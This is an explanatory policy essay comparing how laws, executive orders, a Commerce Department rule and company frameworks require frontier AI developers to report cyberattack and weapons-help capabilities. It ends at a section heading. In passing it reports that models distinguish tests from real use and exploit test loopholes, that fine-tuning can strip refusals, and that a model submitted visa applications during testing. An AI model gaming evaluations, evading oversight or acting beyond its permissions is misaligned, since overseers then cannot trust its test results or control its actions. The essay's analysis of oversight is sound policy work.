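# Mandatory reporting of dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models: cyberattack assistance and weapons help for non-experts

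## How a report on dangerous capabilities is meant to work

Mandatory reporting of dangerous capabilities requires companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to tell a public authority what their own safety tests show. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so a definition has to change as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone, but laws usually define it by the amount of computation used in training, which a company can count.

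The rules respond to an imbalance in what developers and officials can know about a new model. A developer has the model before anyone outside does, and its staff can run whatever tests they like on it. An official usually can't, and may not even know that the model exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that makes this worse for models a company uses only in-house. To show that a law covers such a model, a regulator needs to know how much computation went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the model.

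Waiting until a model is released is a poor option, because some releases can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the trained model.

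Officials also don't know what to forbid. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A reporting mandate is a legal duty on developers to give an authority specified information about their models. It lets a government gather evidence before deciding anything else. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in this way. The companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it for public bodies to check.

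These rules often cover two capabilities, help with cyberattacks and help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They do so because in both fields a lack of skill holds back people who might otherwise do great damage, and a model could supply that skill. The US Commerce Department named both capabilities when it proposed a reporting duty in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

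### From the test to the official's desk

Reporting is meant to work in four steps. The developer tests the model, compares the result with a threshold, and submits a report. An official then reads the report and may act on it. Information can be lost at any step, usually without anyone lying.

A test for dangerous capabilities may be a set of exam questions, a trial with human volunteers, a simulated attack on a computer network, or red-teaming, in which people try in a structured way to find out what harmful things they can get the model to do. The results depend heavily on the safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and account controls that stop a user from reaching an ability the model has. A model that refuses a dangerous question scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. If the developer reports only results from the safeguarded version, the model looks less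 dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a way round the safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists this among the known problems with developers' published results.

The result also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools, extra training and more computing power. A reader who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, the testers didn't try hard enough, or the safeguards got in the way and nobody tried to get past them. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, which Bengio and colleagues count among the main developments of the past year. A dangerous ability could therefore stay hidden even from a developer that looked for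 it in good faith.

The official may not get to choose the test either. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report to the government, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that it never required companies to run any specific evaluation or to report that a particular capability had emerged.

The next step is to compare the test results with a capability threshold, which is a described level of ability at which a law or a company's own policy requires some action. An invented example is "gives a person without laboratory training substantial help towards a biological weapon". Tests produce scores, but thresholds are written in words, so nobody can say whether 70% on a set of virology questions amounts to substantial help unless someone decided beforehand which score would count. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues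 want every report to state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability of concern. Most developers had not done this by mid-2025. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, xAI was then the only company whose safety framework named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and even xAI had not settled which scores would trigger a response.

In practice the comparison can be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. That decision was cautious and probably right. But an official who learns only that a company applied its stricter safeguards will not know whether the tests showed that the model gives meaningful help or only failed to rule it out.

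If a company has to report a model only once it has become unacceptably dangerous, the official will learn of the problem too late to prepare. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues for setting the reporting threshold below the danger threshold, and for setting it very conservatively while the science of testing is young. The paper discusses a hypothetical government-run AI project, but its argument seems to apply to private developers with little change. The drawback of a lower threshold is more reports about models that turn out to be harmless.

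Then the developer writes things down. The best-known form is the system card, a document that the developer publishes with a model and that summarises its safety tests. (Some companies call it a model card.) System cards often look like scientific papers, and McCaslin and colleagues complain that they frequently leave out what a scientific paper would have to include. Among the things their checklist asks for are:

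- the exact version of the model that the developer tested
- which safeguards were active, and how the testers elicited the ability
- how many test questions there were and how many times the testers ran them
- how human beings do on the same test, or why no human comparison makes sense
- how long the staff had to interpret the results before release

The omissions can be innocent. For o3, OpenAI changed the multiple-choice questions in a published test of laboratory protocols into open-ended ones, to make the test harder and more realistic. This probably improved the test, but readers can't compare the score with other scores on the original version unless OpenAI documents the change well.

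Other losses are harder to spot from outside. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another proposal for better reporting, asks developers to state whether they tested a different version of the model from the one they released, and how they deal with "file-drawer" risks, where someone runs a test and never reports it. A report may also be short for a legitimate reason, since a full account of a weapons test might help someone who wants to cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing a statement from that body in the public report.

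A legal duty to report limits what developers can leave out only as far as its wording requires. When SB 53 was before the legislature, a California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Voluntary promises are even looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for information sharing because its framework says it "may" engage governments and would "aim to" tell them about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk.

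Finally, someone has to read the report. In the United States, the federal body that assesses frontier models is a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), known as CAISI until it was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart has, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre may have few people with time to examine a technically demanding report closely.

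President Trump's executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI security gives officials little power to compel a company to act on a report of a dangerous capability. The order expressly does not authorise licensing or preclearance of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials can still ask the company for stronger safeguards, or warn the people who run hospitals and power grids. McCaslin and colleagues stress this use of test results because it gives others time to build defences. They also think good reporting guards against excessive caution as well as too little, since a well-documented finding that a model can't do something is also useful.

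### Three sources of information that are easy to confuse

A capability report gives an authority test results showing what a model can do, whether or not any harm has occurred. An incident report describes something that has gone wrong, such as a break-in by an AI agent or the theft of a model. News coverage tends to call both "AI reporting", but a government can require one without the other.

In October 2026, the White House said it would require AI companies to disclose and remedy incidents like one Anthropic had reported to the State Department (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). During testing, an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had compromised no agency systems. The White House statement named no penalties for companies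 that fail to comply (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The mandate covers incidents rather than capabilities, so a company whose unreleased model proved excellent at designing cyberattacks in testing would have had no incident to report if it had kept the model under control.

Incident reports describe things that happened, so nobody has to argue about whether a test was realistic. Bommasani and colleagues favour them because even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every bad outcome. But incident reports arrive after the event, which is too late for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. SB 53 therefore requires reports both before release and after an incident. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a transparency report with the results of their catastrophic-risk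 assessments before they release a frontier model. They must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat.

The government can also run the tests itself, as it does for car safety in the United States, where a federal agency crashes cars and measures the damage. The closest equivalent for AI is CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards for testing, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Government testers can also write their own questions and keep them secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* reports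 that Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests, since models learn the widely circulated ones.

This kind of testing avoids most of the losses in the chain above, because the official no longer depends on the developer's choice of test or its write-up. The official still needs the developer to provide the model, and the June 2026 order allows access for up to 30 days and only if the company agrees. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but not released it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) quotes Smith, McKenzie and Jones as saying that private auditors who check only what the developer chooses to show are "reviewing assertions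 with a stamp on them". The same seems true of government auditors.

### Stating uplift

Many of these tests try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative. The alternative is usually the internet without an AI model, because a would-be attacker already has internet access.

Suppose researchers give novices a laboratory planning task, and 10% of those with only the internet succeed, compared with 25% of those who also have the model. The uplift can be correctly reported as 15 percentage points, a factor of 2.5, or an increase of 150%, but these figures leave different impressions. "Fifteen points" sounds modest, especially if the report adds that three-quarters of the people with the model still failed, while "two and a half times as likely to succeed" sounds alarming.

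Neither figure can stand in for the other, as a few more invented results show:

| Succeed with the internet only | Succeed with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1.25 times |

The difference is more useful to an official who has an estimate of how many people will attempt the task. Out of 1,000 who try, the model adds 150 successes in the top row and 15 in the middle one. If the official instead has an estimate of how many successes happen already, the ratio is more useful, because multiplying that estimate by the ratio gives the expected number of successes with the model. Both calculations rely on the strong assumptions that study volunteers resemble real attackers and that the study task resembles the real one.

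The choice of baseline can change the measured uplift as much as the arithmetic does. FedScoop explains uplift as assistance beyond what the person already knows, which is a lower baseline than what they could do with the internet. If only 2% of the novices would have succeeded from memory, the same 25% success rate with the model is an uplift of 23 percentage points, or a success rate 12.5 times as high.

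Group size also matters. With 20 people in each group, 10% is two people and 25% is five, and chance could easily produce a difference of three volunteers. An official who has the size of each group and the number who succeeded can work out all of these figures, but "2.5 times" alone isn't enough to work out the 15-point difference or the number of volunteers behind it.

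## What counts as a dangerous capability

Lawmakers and companies have written such different thresholds for judging test results that a developer may have to report a capability under one text but not under another. They disagree most about hacking.

### The legal definitions

The US order of 2023, the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are large models with broad training data that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order lists three ways in which a model might pose such a risk:

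- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws in a wide range of targets
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation

The list begins with "such as", so other abilities could qualify too. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. Paul Scharre, commenting for the think tank CNAS (2023), gave a practical reason for including models that are easy to modify. A few hundred dollars' worth of extra training is often enough to change a model and can remove its refusals.

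California's SB 53 contains no definition of a dangerous capability. An earlier version did, but legislators merged it into the definition of "catastrophic risk", according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. The enacted text, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. The incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must also involve the model doing one of the following:

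- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

In SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the word "assistance" appears only in the item about CBRN weapons. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a payment network, writes the attack with its help, launches it herself and causes $2 billion of damage. On the plain wording of the law, the risk of such an incident isn't a catastrophic risk, because a human supervised the model throughout. It would be one if the model had carried out the same attack by itself.

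The legislature may not have intended this. The law's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that prompted it. A court might rely on those findings to decide that a criminal who types in a target and walks away has not provided "meaningful" oversight. But the law is hard to read as covering a hacker who works alongside the model from start to finish. Companies may report this kind of help anyway, because their own safety policies cover it, but SB 53 doesn't appear to require it.

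The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, copies most of California's definition and closes much of this gap. It adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", so help to a human hacker can count. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", though. Software built to shut down a power grid presumably qualifies, but a convincing fraudulent email might not.

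The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is broader. It says developers should assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and cyber offence, among other risks. Both categories include lowering the barriers for malicious actors as well as increasing the damage they could do, so a model that helps a human hacker can fall within the code.

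President Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, concerns cyber capabilities only. It calls for a classified test of these capabilities to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the order does not define this term. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision about each model, according to *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026). Hickok accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, but it also stops researchers and journalists from learning where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as an open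 question because the framework had not been published.

Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) objects to the focus on cyber capabilities. She wants officials to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities and automated AI research as well. This seems right, because under the order's published terms, a model that could guide a novice in making a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

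### The companies' own thresholds

The laws leave much of the detail to developers. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses those thresholds. Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

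OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives "novice" users meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

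The cyber levels are mainly about automation. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

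OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

OpenAI has no High or Critical level for nuclear and radiological weapons. It lists them as a "research category", meaning it is still working out the risks and how to measure them. It also gives biological tests priority over chemical ones and uses the biological results as indicators for both. The laws treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but a company's report under those laws may be mostly about biology.

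These thresholds may soon change. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still using its existing levels that month, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). SB 53 allows a company to change its thresholds without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification for it. An official comparing two reports from the same company therefore needs to check whether the thresholds changed between them.

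### How the definitions differ

Placing the definitions of weapons help side by side makes their differences easier to see. Quoted words come from the official texts.

| Definition | Who gets the help | Compared with what | How much help | Help with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | "Non-experts" | Not stated | "Substantially" lowers the barrier | Designing, making, acquiring or using a CBRN weapon |
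| SB 53 | Anyone | Public sources other than AI models | "Expert-level" | Creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| FRONTIER Act | Anyone | What is "publicly available" | No minimum stated | Developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon |
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | Enough to develop the threat | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a threat without human intervention |

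The word "novice" can mislead because OpenAI uses it for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which fits a biology graduate but probably not an accountant. The 2023 order doesn't define "non-experts". A trial with accountants could therefore find no uplift from a model that greatly helps biology graduates.

OpenAI's High and Critical levels also leave a gap. High covers help for novices with known threats, while the expert part of Critical covers help for experts with new ones. A model that helped trained scientists produce a known weapon faster might reach neither level. OpenAI may have reasoned that such scientists could manage without the model, but saving them a year of work could still matter.

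None of the definitions in the table has a separate test for help to a state. OpenAI associates its High level with the risk of terrorism by non-state actors. SB 53 doesn't limit who receives the help, so a foreign government's weapons programme seems to count, but the law excludes risks from the lawful activity of the US federal government.

The rules on hacking mostly leave out novices. The 2023 order and OpenAI's framework both describe what the model can automate, regardless of who uses it. A model that coached beginners through simple attacks, one at a time, might enable many more people to commit crimes and still fall below OpenAI's High level. The EU's code covers this case more directly because it includes lowering the barriers to entry for cyberattacks as well as for weapons.

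OpenAI measures uplift against a fixed baseline: the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of AI models. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that never became law, proposed a baseline that would change as smaller AI models improved. It defined "baseline risk" as a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without access to a "covered" frontier model (broadly, one trained with more than 10^26 operations). Smaller models were therefore part of the baseline, and as they improved, the measured uplift from a covered model would shrink even if it gave exactly the same help.

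SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can claim this exclusion by pointing to textbooks or websites, but not by showing that a competitor's AI model gives the same answer.

Suppose a small model that anyone can download for free already gives dangerous advice, and a company then builds a large model that gives the same advice. The large model may still provide a lot of uplift compared with the tools of 2021, but it provides none under the 2024 bill. The free model does not affect SB 53's exclusion for public information. The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply because it has the same exclusion but also counts only assistance that "is not publicly available", and the free model arguably makes the assistance available to everyone.

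There is a reasonable case for each approach. An official deciding whether to restrict a new model wants to know what it adds to the tools people already have. But if every developer compares its model with the last one, small increases can add up to a large danger without anyone reporting a large uplift. The fixed baseline avoids this, but it becomes harder to test against over time because researchers today can't easily give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021.

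These texts use the words "substantially", "expert-level" and "meaningful" to describe how much help a model gives, but none of them quantifies those words. The numbers in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, refer to the size of the harm. OpenAI's framework concerns much greater harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times SB 53's threshold but still below OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm".

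Under SB 53, a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A company might therefore lose billions in market value after a cyberattack even though the damage that counts toward the law's $1 billion threshold is far lower.

The 2023 order covers a model based on what it can do, regardless of the developer's safeguards. SB 53 covers the risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will contribute to harm, and good safeguards reduce that risk. A developer that trusted its safeguards could therefore honestly report a low catastrophic risk from a model with dangerous capabilities. Its framework must still describe how it sets capability thresholds.

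The 2023 order's definition also includes acquiring a weapon, while California's SB 53 covers "creation or release". Advice on buying or stealing an existing weapon therefore fits the order's wording better.

Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, which seems better because the theft would count before anyone had misused the model.

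### One model under each definition

In a hypothetical example, a large company trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and tests whether it helps people with a planning task for a known biological weapon. Among novices with only the internet, 10% succeed, compared with 25% of those who also have the model, a moderate improvement. Experts do equally well with and without it.

Executive Order 14110 would have fitted this model well because its CBRN wording is about non-experts. People could argue over whether a rise of 15 percentage points "substantially" lowers the barrier, but the company would probably have had to report anyway. Until the government set its own technical conditions, the order applied to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Until official testing guidance existed, it also required companies to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on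 whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. If the trial counted as red-teaming, the company would have had to report the result whatever it was.

The phrase "expert-level assistance" makes SB 53 harder to apply. It could mean assistance as good as an expert would give, or assistance that an expert would find useful. The invented model is exempt under the second reading. The first seems more natural because "expert-level" describes the assistance, not the person receiving it. But moderate help to a novice may not be as good as an expert's either. The company could also argue that everything the model told the volunteers is publicly available. An opponent would reply that the novices in the comparison group also had the internet, and most failed. The model must have given the people who used it something they couldn't easily find themselves, even if only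 a clear explanation in the right order.

However that argument was resolved, some information would probably reach the public, because the company's transparency report must summarise its assessments even when the company finds the results reassuring. But there is no set standard for how detailed the summary must be, so the trial might appear only as a sentence stating that the model doesn't provide expert-level assistance.

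Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would not have to answer the question about experts, but it would have to decide whether the model's help is publicly available. Its own trial is evidence that some of it is not. The EU's code probably covers the model too, because a barrier to entry keeps out novices, but the company could dispute whether the change is large enough to be significant.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model may qualify as High but clearly not as Critical. The planning task doesn't establish that it is High, because High requires help that enables novices to create a threat, and a good plan is only part of that. The trial also used today's internet as its baseline. If AI-written search results helped the comparison group, the uplift over 2021 tools could be larger than 15 points.

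Executive Order 14409 would not cover the model on the strength of this trial, as its classified test concerns cyber capability.

If the model gives the same moderate help with hacking to novices who direct every step, SB 53 does not cover it, because a human is supervising. The help probably falls below OpenAI's High level too, unless coaching novices removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks. The FRONTIER Act would cover it only if the novices were building a "cyber weapon". The 2023 order would probably not cover it, because the order refers to "powerful" operations and automated discovery of flaws. The EU's code would cover it most clearly.

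### Training computation as a stand-in

Under most of these laws, a model's capabilities matter only if it was trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Developers count computation in operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, which is 1 followed by 26 zeros. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and presumes that a model above it has the high-impact capabilities that bring stricter duties. A developer can contest those duties.

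The 2023 order also required owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations and about 28 hours to reach 10^25. Real training runs take longer because clusters don't run at their theoretical maximum.

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can tell whether the law applies without first testing its model for dangerous capabilities. A company planning a large training run can estimate the number of operations before it starts, and outsiders can roughly check that number from how many chips were used and for how long. If the law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, a developer could skip the tests and claim that the law didn't apply. The threshold also spares small companies and university laboratories from paying for expensive safety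 tests on models far behind the frontier.

The case against using computation to identify dangerous models is that it measures how much work went into training. Better training methods can produce the same ability, and the same danger, with less work. The California legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

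Coverage of narrow models is a particular weakness. The 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of organisms. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent, and they cover only models with broad training data and general-purpose outputs, so a specialised biological model would fall outside them however much computation it used. The 2024 bill included models designed for biology or chemistry, but only above 10^26 operations, which seems to defeat the purpose of the lower threshold.

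Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. SB 53 adds the computation used for later training to the original total, so developers can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. But a small model can also learn from a large model's answers, and the law doesn't mention counting the large model's computation towards the small one's total. Training computation excludes the computation a model does when someone uses it, so letting a model spend longer on a problem can improve its results without bringing it closer to the threshold.

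Some laws try to limit these problems by adding a financial test, but this can also exclude a dangerous model. Under SB 53, only a developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, must summarise its risk assessments. If the invented model came from a start-up with $100 million in revenue, its public report could consist of a website address, a release date, the supported languages and a few other basic facts. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower revenue threshold of $50 million over three years, but the developer must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a well-funded start-up with modest sales, but not one with no sales.

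A fixed number also goes out of date. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though she would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. If those advances let developers build the same dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the obvious response would be to lower the threshold. The bill's defenders could answer that cheaper computing will carry many ordinary models over the current threshold, and that only raising it will keep the rules focused on the frontier. Both problems are real, so it seems unwise to allow a correction for only one. The 2024 bill was more flexible. Under it, the Commerce Department would recommend changes to the bill's definition at least every two years, based on models' CBRN and cyber capabilities.

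Executive Order 14409 sets its threshold by capability rather than by a proxy such as compute. But the test is classified, so a developer can't predict whether its next model will qualify, and nobody outside the government can check the result. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that doesn't want to know whether its model qualifies can decline. A compute threshold is a better way to decide who must test and report, even if it doesn't identify dangerous models well.

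By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold meets all three criteria better than a capability threshold, so California will probably keep one, though the number may change.

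## The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to collect red-team results

The first US attempt to make developers report dangerous capabilities began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from companies for national defence.

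The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, took on the job. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What companies had to report

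BIS published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It commits BIS to asking each company about four subjects:

- current and planned work on training dual-use foundation models, including how the company protects the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how the company protects them
- the model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing", and what the company has done to improve those results or otherwise meet its safety objectives
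- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

The last of these is very broad, and under the rule the questions "may not be limited to" the four subjects. BIS could therefore have asked about almost any test a company had run, including trials with human volunteers that the company might not consider red-teaming.

But the rule, like the order, didn't prescribe a test. Biden had planned for NIST to fill part of this gap. Under the order's reporting clause (Federal Register, 2023), developers were to report results from red-teaming "based on guidance developed by NIST". NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to set out procedures developers could use to run such tests. It's unclear whether "based on" would have required a company to run the tests NIST described, or only to follow NIST's methods if it chose to test.

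Until NIST produced the guidance, the order required companies to report existing red-teaming results on a short list of dangers. These included help for non-state actors with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The list omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the order's definition of a dual-use model includes them and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned them when it announced the rule. A company that had tested its model only on chemical weapons would have had nothing to report under this list, but BIS could still have asked for the results under its broad fourth subject.

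The list also refers to "non-state actors", while the definition refers to "non-experts". A terrorist group with two trained microbiologists is a non-state actor, but it includes experts. A test with novices would provide little evidence of how much a model could help such a group.

NIST's AI Safety Institute published draft guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models in July 2024, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule to Establish* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its rule about two months later and left NIST out of it. The regulation defines red-teaming only in general terms and doesn't explain which tests count as "relevant". BIS repeated the interim list of dangers only when explaining why the government needed the information.

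Leaving specific tests out of the regulation was reasonable, because a test fixed in 2024 would probably have been too easy for the models of 2026. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, pointed out that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was at an early stage, and asked BIS to refine its questions over time. But each company could choose its own tests, so BIS might have received results that it couldn't compare. BIS could have reduced this problem by sending every company the same detailed questions, because the rule let it write new questions without a new regulation.

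The proposed rule did not require companies to test their models, so a developer that had done no red-teaming on cyberattacks could truthfully have reported that it had no results.

### The quarterly procedure

Any "covered U.S. person" whose activities passed one of two thresholds would have had to notify BIS. The term includes US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. The rule's definition of a company expressly includes universities and research centres, so non-profit status would not have exempted an organisation.

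The first threshold was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. AI training consists largely of such pairs, so a company that counted each pair as one operation would get half the official total. For example, a run with 6 × 10^25 pairs comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations under the rule, which is above the threshold. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

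The second threshold applied to computing clusters, whether or not their owners trained models on them. BIS kept the order's figure for computing speed but raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It also dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so a company couldn't have avoided the rule by spreading a cluster across several buildings.

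Companies would have to email BIS their plans for the following six months by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it, as many times as necessary. If BIS asked for clarification, the company would have seven days but could ask for more time. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

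If the rule had taken effect, a company that decided in March to start a large training run in August would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May, and a request for clarification on 10 June would have needed a reply by 17 June. BIS would have learned about the model fairly quickly, before training began, but there would have been no red-team results yet because the model would not have existed.

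The schedule works less well once the model exists. Suppose testers discover on 16 January, a day after a notification date, that the model is very good at breaking into computer networks. The company's next notification is due on 15 April. Even if BIS sends its questions that day, the company has until 15 May to answer them, nearly four months after the discovery. The rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions, so the delay could be longer. BIS might have used the Defense Production Act's subpoena power to get the results sooner, but only if it already had a reason to ask.

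The wording also leaves some doubt about whether BIS would have received these results. BIS would send its questions after a company notified it of "applicable activities", which the rule defines as large training runs and large clusters. A company that had finished training and planned no new run or cluster could argue that it had no applicable activities, even if it was still testing its models. BIS's explanation of the rule suggests otherwise, since BIS expects companies to report any "additions, updates, or changes" to what they reported before. The leading developers start large runs so often that the problem might rarely have arisen. It would still have been sensible to require companies to notify BIS when they had new test results.

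### Information without a power to intervene

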